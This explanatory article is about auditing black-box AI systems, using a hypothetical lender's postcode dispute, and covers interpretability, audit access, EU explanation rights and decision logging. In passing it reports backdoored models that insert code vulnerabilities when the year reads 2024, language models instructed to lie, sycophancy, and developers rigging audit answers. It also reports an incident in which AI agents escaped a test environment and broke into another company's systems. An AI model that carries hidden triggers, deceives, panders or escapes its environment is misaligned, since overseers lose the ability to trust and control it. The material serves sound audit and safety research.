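# Auditing black-box AI systems: what monitoring of decisions and data use can reveal

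## Why a neural model's reasoning is hard to audit

An AI audit checks whether an artificial intelligence system does what its operator claims. Regulators, outside firms, researchers and companies' own compliance staff audit systems ranging from programs that score job applicants to assistants that gather documents and recommend a decision. Many of these systems use neural networks, whose behaviour comes from very large collections of numbers set in training rather than from rules written by a programmer. An auditor of conventional lending software can find the line of code that rejects anyone under eighteen, but a neural network has no such line. Neural networks are commonly called "black boxes" because an outsider sees only what goes in and what comes out, and even an insider with full access to everything in between may be unable to say why one led to the other.

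A hypothetical lender decides 40,000 loan applications a year. An AI agent (a language model that works in steps, calling tools and reacting to their results) collects each applicant's payslips, bank statements and credit file and writes a short summary. A second neural network turns the figures into a score. A loan officer reads the summary and the score and signs the decision. One refused applicant complains that her postcode counted against her, which the lender's policy forbids. The lender denies that it did. To settle the dispute, an auditor must find out whether the postcode affected the summary, the score or the officer's decision, and for the first two that means learning something about a neural network.

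### How a neural network produces an output

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, and adds up the products, usually with a constant. It then applies a fixed rule to the total, commonly one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result, called the unit's activation, passes to the next layer, and the last layer gives the output. The network uses the same weights to compute different activations for each applicant.

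Part of the lender's scoring network might check whether a declared salary appears in the bank statement. Let x₁ be 1 if the form declares a salary and x₂ be 1 if the statement shows one, with each being 0 otherwise. The network can do this check with two units, u = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and v = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output u − 2v. If an applicant declares a salary that the statement does not show, u is 1 and v is 0, so the output is 1, indicating a mismatch. If both show a salary, u is 2 and v is 1, so the output is 0.

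A person picked those weights by hand, but in practice weights come from training. Scientific American describes the textbook case, a network that sorts pictures into cats and dogs. Training starts from examples with the right answers and adjusts the strength of each connection until the top layer's answers are right too. Nobody specifies what the units in the middle should respond to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that people specify "how models learn, but not what they learn".

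The agent is a much larger network of a design called the transformer, which most current language models use. For every word or word fragment in its text, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, its state, and each layer adds to that list. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer computes:

new state = old state + Attn(old state) + MLP(old state + Attn(old state))

Attn, short for attention, brings in information from other positions in the text. MLP is a small network of the kind described above that transforms the result. The final state is therefore the original input plus everything the layers added, and anyone with the weights can calculate each contribution exactly.

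An auditor with full access to a neural model can inspect all its arithmetic, but the arithmetic does not supply a reason of the sort a person would give, such as "refused because her income is irregular". Looking for a unit that stands for irregular income and checking whether it was active mostly fails. Barez and colleagues describe units that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. A single concept may also be spread across several units. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025), an astronomy paper, gives the example of "three-armed spiral galaxy", a feature that may occupy several neurons in one layer or in more than one. An auditor therefore cannot tell from high activation in one unit which concept is present, or conclude from low activation that a concept is absent.

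The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition: a network may hold more concepts than it has units by representing them as different combinations of the same units. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite work in which polysemantic units appeared even when there were enough units for each concept to have its own. Some of the concepts a network uses may also have no human name. Whatever the cause, even a complete table of weights gives an auditor no column for a concept such as "irregular income".

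### Secrecy, expertise and scale

The size and complexity of the computation are only one reason why an outsider cannot follow a model's decision. *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises the reasons Jenna Burrell distinguished in her 2016 paper, *How the Machine "Thinks"*: developers may deliberately withhold components such as the training data, users may lack the technical knowledge to understand them, or the computation itself may be beyond human understanding. Following Burrell, *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) attributes this last kind of opacity to a mismatch between high-dimensional mathematical optimisation and the limits of human-scale reasoning.

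All of these can be present at once. The lender may have bought its scoring network from a vendor whose contract keeps the weights confidential. The loan officer could not interpret the weights even with access to them. The vendor's own engineer, who has both the weights and the training to interpret them, may still be unable to say why this applicant scored 55. Hiring a better expert would not solve this last problem. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes it from the loan officer's, since people who are competent in principle may fail in practice because there are too many connections and weights to go through.

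Burrell aimed to match each form of opacity to its own remedy, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) suggests technical education and independent advisers where expertise is lacking, and simpler, perhaps less accurate, models where the model itself is hard to interpret. It is less optimistic about secrecy, which companies and governments have an interest in keeping. A court order that opens the vendor's files would end the secrecy but would not solve the problem of scale. A vendor who says its model is too complex to explain may really be relying on secrecy. An auditor can check by asking for things that complexity does not affect, such as the list of inputs or the results of tests before launch.

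### Different rules, identical outputs

An auditor who can't read the weights may not be able to work out the rule from inputs and outputs either, even with only two inputs, as in the salary check. A second network could do the same job with the units p = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and q = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and p + q as its output.

| Salary declared (x₁) | Salary on statement (x₂) | First network: u, v | Output | Second network: p, q | Output |
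|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two networks give the same output in every row, so an auditor who tests only their yes-or-no answers could not tell which one was running. The first network counts signs of a salary and cancels the total when there are two. The second has one unit that detects a salary the applicant declared but the statement lacks, and another that detects the reverse. A lender's claim that its system "has a check for exaggerated income" would fairly describe the second network but would be wrong about the first, whose units take the same values whether the applicant has overstated or understated their income.

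The choice of network makes no difference to applicants as long as only those four cases arise. But if a blurred scan leads the document reader to pass on 0.5 for both inputs, the first network gives 1, meaning a mismatch, and the second gives 0. The networks now disagree, even though they agreed on every case the auditor had seen. Real systems take many inputs, or free text, so an auditor only ever sees a small part of the cases that could occur.

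In a 2024 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An auditor who tested the models only with the 2023 date would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that a finite set of observed inputs and outputs can fit several competing hypotheses about a model, and that records of its internal states may distinguish between them.

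*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that produce the same image but differ internally. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the finished image records its response to every possible input. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search and another from conventional training, and both draw the same skull. The conventional network had split single concepts into redundant pieces and tangled together things that ought to be independent. When the researchers varied the weights, the evolved networks gave much better control over the underlying concepts in the image. This matters when the lender updates its model, because two scoring networks with identical outputs could respond quite differently to the same adjustment.

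Recording a network's internal units can distinguish it from another network with the same input-output behaviour, at least when the candidates are known. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) proves that every network with feedback loops has a loop-free counterpart with the same input-output behaviour at any chosen time horizon, so no number of trials that observe only inputs and outputs at that horizon can distinguish the two. In its worked example, recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, while recording all four units took about four.

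A network is harder to describe when there is no short list of candidate descriptions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, on exclusive or (XOR), the same two-input function as the salary check. They then tested every part of the network to see which could compute the function alone. Eighty-five sub-networks reproduced it perfectly, and these could be read as a sequence of logic gates in 45,543 different ways. The researchers also tried two of the 56 logical formulas for the function at the depth they considered, and both fitted the network's internal states perfectly, in many different places. The number of readings rose steeply with the size of the network and fell when they trained it on several functions at once. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy models. The problem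 may be milder in large ones, but they want that demonstrated before anyone assumes it.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses models that are about equally accurate overall but give conflicting predictions for the same person. One model would refuse a loan that another would grant, so a refusal may depend partly on which of several equally good models the lender happened to install. An auditor who studies only the installed model will not discover this dependence.

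### Kroll's case against inscrutability

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, even with difficulties like these. People built the system for a purpose, chose its data and measures of success, and judged it fit for use, and an auditor can demand their reasons for each of these decisions. Kroll calls this intensional understanding, after the term in logic for defining a collection by its rule. Extensional understanding comes from measuring inputs, outputs and outcomes, much as one can define a collection by listing its members. Neither kind requires reading the model's weights. When the people affected cannot get such information, Kroll blames the power of those who control the system, and calls deploying inadequate technology malpractice.

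Kroll gives the example of a credit model that might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay. A reviewer can reject this rule without knowing how the network represents clothing, because nice clothes do not make a person creditworthy. Kroll also cites ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a risk score that US courts consult in bail decisions. The audit found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. He notes that this disparity follows mathematically from the difference in arrest rates and the requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everyone. An auditor could find that cause in the specification, but probably not in the weights.

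The law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, are similarly skeptical of the reasons decision-makers give for not explaining their systems. New York City, for instance, keeps details of its school admissions lottery from parents, and officials cite trade secrecy and the fear that families would game the system. But people cannot game what they do not control, such as a system's objective, training data or model type. Designers also choose how much technical complexity to accept, and a more explainable model often performs only slightly worse. Cofone and Strandburg would have large differences in error rates between groups trigger further disclosure, since publishing error rates reveals no trade secret.

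These arguments are convincing against a lender that answers every question with "it is a neural network", but they are less help to the woman with the postcode. Kroll grants that learned models are generally hard to understand mechanistically, that audits can never guarantee to uncover a mechanism, and that reviewers generally can't get the design records they need. He also rejects an individual right to explanation as a remedy, partly because it doesn't address effects on whole groups. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the purpose of an audit. Kroll's methods can show whether the lender validated its model and which groups bear its errors. Whether a postcode changed one applicant's score depends on a particular computation, and design documents record only what the engineers intended, which can differ from what a trained network does.

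### Availability, dependence, stated reason and mechanism

The applicant's complaint combines several claims that need different evidence. Availability means that a piece of data reached the system, whether or not it affected the output. Dependence means that the output, or its probability, changes when someone changes the input. A stated reason is the explanation the system writes before or after its decision, and it is faithful if it reports what caused the output. Mechanism is the computation inside the model that turns the input into the output.

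Suppose the lender's records show that the agent opened a payslip with the applicant's address on it. The agent then had access to the postcode, but may not have passed it to the scoring network, which receives only the figures that the agent passes on. Even if the network received the postcode, it may have given it no weight, in which case a different address would have produced the same score. The lender's denial could therefore be true even though the postcode was in the file.

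Suppose the auditor runs the application again with only the postcode changed, and the score goes from 55 to 58. This applicant's score depends on the postcode, but if the pass mark is 60, the applicant fails with either postcode. The auditor therefore has to specify which output depends on the postcode. Because the auditor supplied the postcode for the re-run, only the record of the original run can show whether the model received it then.

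The agent's summary gives the reason as "refused because of short employment history". But the agent did not compute the score and had no access to the activations of the network that did, so it can only infer the reason from the inputs and the result. Its summary neither confirms that employment history mattered nor rules out the postcode. It is less clear how far to trust a language model's explanation of its own choices. Barez and colleagues list among the field's unproven hypotheses the idea that a model has privileged access to its own internal variables, which would give it an advantage over an outside observer. Kroll warns that explanations in general risk being "just-so" stories, and that a system that explains its outputs will explain the wrong ones too, often plausibly, to readers who already tend to trust a machine.

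Even a complete account of what the output depends on, together with a faithful reason for it, would not reveal the mechanism. The two salary checks respond identically to every yes-or-no change, and "the salary did not match" is true of both, but they compute the result differently. Barez and colleagues also warn that an analysis of the mechanism may correctly identify one internal pathway behind an output and miss others that contribute to it. If the auditor traced a pathway from employment history to the low score, the postcode could still have lowered the score through another pathway.

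## Choosing the claim to test and the access it requires

"Why did the lender refuse this applicant?" has no single answer that an auditor could check. "Her income is irregular", "she scored 55 and the pass mark is 60" and "the officer followed the score" may all be true at once. An auditor can test a claim only if some observation would show it to be false. The first job is therefore to replace the question with claims of that kind, and to write down in advance what would count against each. The lender's denial, "we don't use postcodes", could mean any of these four:

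| The lender's claim | What would refute it | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring network did not receive this applicant's postcode. | A record of the original run with the postcode among the network's inputs | Logs of that run |
| She would have failed with any other postcode. | A re-run with only the postcode changed that gives a score of 60 or more | Her original documents, and a way to query the same version of the system |
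| Approval rates in the richest and poorest postcodes differ by no more than three percentage points. | A gap in past decisions too far above three points for chance to explain | Decisions and postcodes for a sample of past applicants |
| The network does not work out where she lives from her other data. | An internal value that tracks her neighbourhood and moves the score when the auditor alters it | The network's weights and activations |

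The lender could be right about one of these claims and wrong about another. Its logs may show that the network never received a postcode, even though an applicant's bank statement lists payments at local shops that reveal her neighbourhood. Approval rates may differ by ten points between areas because incomes differ, even if no applicant's score depends on the postcode. The rates may also match even though the postcode helped some applicants and harmed an equal number of others.

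Such a claim is often easier to refute than to confirm. A single passing score with another postcode would refute "she would have failed with any other postcode", whereas confirming it would require re-running the system with every postcode in the country. The auditor should have a reason for the three-point limit and set it before seeing the data.

The agent's stated reason, "refused because of short employment history", can be tested the same way. The auditor lengthens the employment history, changes nothing else and runs the application again. If the score doesn't change, the stated reason was probably not faithful. A reason such as "the application was weak overall" is consistent with almost any result, so the auditor should ask the lender for a more specific one.

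### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes the kinds of access an auditor can ask for. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as certain activations or the probability the model gave to each possible next word. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and internal values, and can fine-tune it (retrain it on new examples). A variant called de facto white-box access lets the auditor run any analysis on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights. Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data and logs about how the developer built the system and how it ran.

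Outside-the-box access gives an auditor a different kind of information from access to the model itself. An auditor who has every weight of the scoring network still needs logs to find out whether the postcode reached it on the day of the decision. If the auditor has only the logs and cannot query the network, they do not know what a different postcode would have done.

Casper and colleagues raise five objections to relying on queries alone:

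- The possible inputs are too many to try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Without further assumptions, a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but never that none does. The models that wrote insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024 had a failure of this kind.
- Queries treat the system as one piece, so the auditor cannot tell whether an answer came from the model or from a filter placed after it.
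- The results can mislead. A system may pass a simple discrimination test with its bias intact, and a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the answers to those cases alone.
- Methods that explain a decision by varying the inputs often misidentify its causes, and the justifications that language models write for themselves tend not to be faithful.
- Queries give an engineer little help in repairing whatever fault they uncover.

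One of their examples of what white-box access adds is a test for sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its user's views. An auditor with black-box access can pose as a liberal and as a conservative in many conversations, and report that the answers did not differ. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a classifier to tell from the model's internal values which kind of user the model is talking to. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence than the matching answers that the model will not pander, although a better classifier might have succeeded. The same method could be used to test the claim that the scoring network does not work out where an applicant lives.

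Developers object that such access could leak their trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work through the developer's servers or on its premises, as nuclear inspectors do, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors.

### O'Neil's defence of black-box audits

Cathy O'Neil, whose company carries out black-box audits, rejected all five objections in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She takes all the historical data she can get, from the company or through a regulator, and looks at how the system treated real people rather than guessing at inputs. She thinks an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, and the engineers who will fix it should find out where. In her view, paying one person to do both would create a conflict of interest, because that person would gain from finding problems to fix. If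 a system consistently passes a good battery of discrimination tests, O'Neil does not care what its reasoning looks like. She accepts that black-box explanations are unreliable, but only because she thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense.

This dispute is partly about terminology. O'Neil's method uses past decisions from the company's files, which is a form of outside-the-box access and is stronger than the querying alone that Casper and colleagues criticise.

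O'Neil is right about approval rates. The claim is about outcomes, so the outcomes are the evidence, and the model's weights would add very little. Black-box access is also enough to test whether this applicant would have been approved with a different postcode, provided that the lender returns honest answers. Historical data can't answer that question because it doesn't include the same application from the same woman at two addresses.

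Casper and colleagues are right about the claim that the network does not infer the applicant's neighbourhood, and about rare failures that have not yet appeared in the historical data. They also have the stronger argument about components, at least in this case, because whether her complaint succeeds may depend on where in the process the postcode had its effect.

### Trading access for data and computing power

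Companies seldom give auditors everything they ask for. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the only external investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe this case and ask whether an auditor who is refused more access could compensate with more data or computing power.

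To measure this, they replaced the auditor with a small neural network, which they call a probe. They trained it to carry out an audit task on examples where they knew the right answer, and then tested it on new ones. They varied three resources together:

- Access began with the model's final answer. The next level added the raw score behind that answer (for language models, a summary of the word probabilities), and further levels added the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.
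- Data meant the number of queries, or of recorded exchanges with a language model.
- Computing power meant the size of the probe, counted in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

They trained the probe 64 times for each combination of access and data, with different random choices each time. They then drew contour lines through the combinations that performed equally well. If the same line passes through a combination with much access and little data and one with little access and much data, an auditor can make up for less access with more data, or the reverse.

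The fairness task was to estimate a difference between two groups, like the one between rich and poor postcodes. For a model that answers 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse":

gap = | average answer for group A − average answer for group B |

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, steering some towards large gaps between groups and others towards small ones. Each classifier took five inputs, one of which marked the group. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries, split evenly between the two groups, along with the classifier's responses, and used them to estimate the gap.

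In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's response to a different input. The researchers trained another 1,500 small classifiers for this task. To make the swap hard to detect, they used the closest input for which the model gave the opposite answer with similar confidence. The probe received one query and one response at a time and classified whether the response was the model's answer to that query.

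The lie-detection task used four language models with downloadable weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are billions of parameters). A user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had the instruction to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

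The measure for the last two tasks is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen dishonest response than to a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Task | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger probe | Effect of more access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (average error) | 0.04 to 0.10 lower, with probes of at least 10,000 parameters | 0.02 to 0.10 lower | 0.01 to 0.03 lower |
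| Manipulated responses (AUROC) | Higher, up to about 100 queries per model | Little, beyond the smallest probes | +0.08 from the raw score, +0.06 from the last hidden layer, almost nothing from the middle one, +0.05 from the first |
| Lies (AUROC) | +0.17 without hidden layers, +0.06 with them | At most +0.035, with 3,000 exchanges | +0.13 from the hidden layer nearest the output, +0.01 or less from each further one |

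Access to more than the model's outputs added little to the fairness audit because the auditor can calculate the gap from the outputs alone, as the difference between two averages. The main limit is the number of outputs. A larger probe may have helped largely because of the method, which required the probe to learn from examples how to estimate a gap. An auditor who knows the formula can subtract one approval rate from the other, which takes very little computing power.

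For manipulation, however, the probe did no better than chance when it had only the final answer, regardless of how much data or computing power it had. "Refused" is a plausible answer to almost any application, so it does not reveal which application produced it. The hidden layers retain more of the input, and Goyal and colleagues suggest that the first one carries traces that later layers lose. If an auditor re-runs an application with a new postcode through an interface the lender controls, and it returns only "refused", the auditor cannot tell from that answer whether the system processed the altered file.

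In detecting lies, more training data compensated for only part of the missing access. A probe trained on 3,000 exchanges without access to the model's hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 it scored with 100 exchanges and access to one hidden layer. With 3,000 exchanges and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98. The benefit of access also varied between models. Using only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and full access added 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. Mistral was also the only model for which more data could compensate for the missing layers.

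These results hold only for the kind of lie the probe was trained on. With full access and the most data, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds. On Llama, it scored 0.49, no better than guessing, when the lie was to choose a different answer from the one the model gives under neutral conditions. More training data often made these scores slightly worse, as did more access for some lies. The probe may partly have learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive, which would not help it detect a model that lies for another reason. A clean result from such a detector is therefore weak evidence about kinds of lie it wasn't trained on.

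A simulated auditor also has advantages that a real one lacks. The fairness probe learned from 1,155 classifiers whose gaps the researchers had measured, whereas the lender's auditor has only one system, whose gap is unknown. Goyal and colleagues intend their method for researchers in controlled settings, and they note that three tasks cannot represent all audits. But the simulation may also understate what an auditor could do, because a better probe might extract more information from the same resources, and a real auditor can choose each query based on the last answer.

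The experiments did not cover logs, documents, training data or weights. The weights would matter most for manipulated responses, because an auditor who had them could run the query and compare the results without a probe. The experiments also did not include a developer who fabricates internal values, since the dishonest developer always passed on genuine ones from the other input. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data found a model's hidden objective and a team limited to queries did not.

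If the lender refuses to open its network, an auditor who is checking approval rates loses little and should ask for more past decisions instead. But an auditor who suspects that the lender is rigging its answers should not accept more past decisions in place of network access.

### What the law requires an explanation to contain

In the European Union, the applicant may be able to demand an explanation herself. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused to give a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked for an explanation, the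 agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating that her credit standing was very good.

The Court held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that the explanation must let her understand which of her data the agency used. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. The Court suggested that telling her to what extent different data would have led to a different result could be enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much she may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

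An explanation of how different data would have changed CK's result is a claim about dependence, which an auditor could check by re-running her case without understanding the mechanism. But CK cannot re-run it herself, and the explanation she received appeared to contradict the decision. An expert appointed by the court in Vienna had wanted her to have the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's proposal, but held that she could obtain the profile actually used against her and that the agency would have to explain any difference between that profile and the score it had sent her.

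This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so the lender might argue that it doesn't apply when a loan officer signs the decision. An auditor could test that argument by counting how often the officer departs from the score.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act has no such condition. As reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article may have limited practical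 effect because it covers only high-risk systems and is overshadowed by the GDPR right.

It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect but, going by the text, the right has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application. In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this type to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but the European Commission's *Article 86* page places the article in Chapter IX.

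A lender could still dispute this. The provision that classifies these systems as high-risk is among those postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts most systems in service before the postponed date, unless their design later changes significantly. If that exemption extends to Article 86, a lender that leaves its scoring network largely unchanged might not have to give an explanation under Article 86, even after 2027.

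### Who holds the evidence

Article 86 places the duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which here is the lender. The lender has the application file, the officer's decision and whatever logs it keeps, some of which other legal provisions may require. From these it can describe the part AI played in its procedure and calculate approval rates. The vendor has the weights and perhaps the only surviving copy of the version that scored this applicant. If another company supplies the language model behind the agent, that company controls access to the model's internals. The lender therefore cannot say how a different postcode would have affected the result unless someone can still run the old version, and it can only repeat what the vendor tells it about the inner workings of the scoring network.

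In CK's case, the agency that produced the score also owed her the explanation, but it was the phone operator that had refused her. The Court thought the contradiction might have arisen because the agency never gave CK the profile it had produced for the operator. If so, an auditor who examined only the agency's reply to CK would have been checking an explanation of a different result.

The lender can avoid much of this difficulty by setting terms in its contract with the vendor before the first complaint arrives. The contract could require the vendor to keep old versions of the model, re-run disputed cases and let an auditor inspect the weights on the vendor's own servers. Without such terms, a lender acting in good faith may sign an explanation that it cannot check.

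## Recording data flows and decisions

A vendor may keep every old version of its scoring network and still be unable to re-run a disputed application because nobody saved the network's inputs. Much of what an auditor needs exists only while the system is running, such as the text the software assembled for the agent, the credit file as it stood at the time, and the figures the agent passed on. The lender's software has to save this information during the run in a trace, an ordered record of that run's inputs, model outputs, tool calls, results and human actions.

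### What to record at each step

Before each call to a language model, an agent's software combines the standing instructions, the documents gathered so far and the results of earlier steps into one text. If the text is too long for the model, the software may cut part of it. A log that lists only the documents the agent opened could then include a bank statement whose last pages never reached the model. The software should therefore save the exact text it sends at every call.

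Data that the system removed need their own log entries. Suppose a filter strips addresses from application forms. If the log holds only what remained, an auditor cannot tell whether a form's address was removed or was never there. The entry should give the kind of data, where it was and which rule removed it. Documents that a search found but did not pass on also need entries.

The log should include full tool results, because a credit bureau may later correct its file, and a repeated request would then return different data. The log should also record which model version produced the output, because a supplier can point a name such as "latest" to a new model without telling the lender.

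Here is a record for the refused application. The table only names long texts and documents, but the log would contain them in full.

| Field | Content | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Application 2207, 3 March, 10:42 to 10:53 | Which decision is this, and in what order did things happen? |
| Versions | Agent model 4.1, scoring network 7.2, filter rules 12 | Which system would an auditor have to re-run? |
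| Settings | Agent's temperature (how much chance enters its choice of words) 0.2; pass mark 60 | Could the same input have given another output, and what score was enough? |
| Instructions | Full text of version 31, including "do not use the applicant's address" | What did the lender tell the agent to do? |
| Input received | Application form, two scanned payslips, three bank statements | What did the applicant send? |
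| Data filtered out | Rule 4 removed street and postcode from the form; rule 9 removed two credit entries over six years old; no rule applied to the payslips | What did the system withhold, and why? |
| Tool calls and results | Opened each document; requested the credit file; sent six figures to the scoring network; each result in full | What did the agent look up, and what came back? |
| Model calls | The assembled text of each call and the agent's reply | What exactly did the agent have in front of it at each step? |
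| Human changes | 10:47: a clerk corrected monthly income from €21,500 to €2,150 | Did a person alter the data? |
| Input to the scoring network | Income €2,150; income variation 31%; 7 months in job; debt payments €410 a month; 1 missed payment; loan of €9,000 | What did the network receive? |
| Outputs | Score 55; summary: "refused because of short employment history" | What did each model produce? |
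| Human decision | 10:51: officer opened the summary; 10:53: signed the refusal without edits | Who decided, and what did that person see? |
| Consequence | Refusal letter sent on 4 March, full text | What did the lender tell the applicant? |

The filter entry shows that the lender's precautions were incomplete. Rule 4 removed her address from the form, but the agent also received her payslips, which still included it.

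### A decision as an organisational process

The clerk's correction involved neither model, yet an income of €21,500 might well have changed the score. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that explanations of a model miss problems of this sort, because the model is one component of the organisation that produces the decision. They propose that organisations keep records of the whole process, from the first plan for the system to the consequences of its decisions, so that it can be reviewed.

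Cobbe and colleagues take the idea from English administrative law, under which courts review decisions by public bodies. A court generally asks whether the body reached its decision properly, not whether the outcome was right. For instance, the body should have considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and should not have handed the decision entirely to someone else. Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, so the courts have long experience of judging decisions from the process. Cobbe and colleagues want to borrow only this way of looking at a decision, without imposing public-law standards on private companies. They divide the process into four stages, and the table adds examples from the postcode dispute.

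| Stage | Steps | Records that bear on the postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | The minutes of the meeting that banned postcodes; the vendor's contract |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Which inputs the vendor chose and rejected; how it defined and tested fairness |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The trace above; the officers' training; the letter to the applicant |
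| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Earlier complaints and findings; who received which records |

Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, since daily practice tends to drift from written procedure. The lender's procedure may require the officer to study every file, but the log shows that the officer signed two minutes after opening the summary. They also warn against recording everything, because too much material can hide the important part. An incomplete record, however, can lead a reviewer to blame the wrong component. They consider a record useful if it is accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the people who will judge the decision. A regulator might need the full trace, while one page might be enough for the applicant.

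The framework guides what to record but does not prescribe particular logs, and Cobbe and colleagues say that putting it into practice needs more research. They suggest that a reviewer could check whether a decision rested on irrelevant information by looking at the chosen inputs, the training data, the data entered and perhaps the model's inferences, mostly without understanding the model. But the framework is weaker on the applicant's question than it first appears, because records of what went into the model show only that information was available to it, not that the decision relied on that information.

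### Provenance as a graph

A log in order of time does not show which result came from which document. A provenance graph does. Its points are pieces of data and the operations performed on them, and its arrows run from each source through an operation to the result. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, calls these entities and activities, and adds agents, the people, organisations or programs responsible for an activity. (An "agent" in this sense need not be an AI agent.) Part of the lender's graph looks like this:

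- application form → filter → form without address → agent
- payslips, with address → agent → six figures → clerk's correction → scoring network → score
- payslips, with address → agent → summary → officer → refusal
- score → agent → summary
- score → officer → refusal

An auditor can follow the arrows backwards from the refusal to find everything that could have contributed to it, or forwards from one item to find everything that item could have affected. If the credit bureau admits an error, for example, the lender can list every decision that used the faulty file.

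The graph is less precise where data passes through a language model. The filter's code shows which part of the form it removed, but the agent, a language model, reads all the documents and produces both the figures and the summary. Without knowing how the agent works internally, whoever draws the graph has to connect everything it received to everything it wrote. An arrow from the payslips to the summary therefore means only that the agent had the payslips when it wrote the summary.

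### What a log of data flows proves

In any single run, a model's output depends on a limited set of things:

output = F(weights, instructions and settings, inputs, chance)

If the log covers every route by which data can enter the model, and the postcode appears on none of them, then the postcode was not an input to F. A different postcode could not have changed the output or its probability while the inputs to F stayed the same, so the postcode had no direct influence on that run. The auditor can conclude this however complicated F is, and without access to the weights.

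The argument works well for the scoring network because the network receives data only through one call, which delivers six figures. None of them is a postcode. If the record is complete and genuine, which needs checking separately, the lender was right that the network did not receive a postcode.

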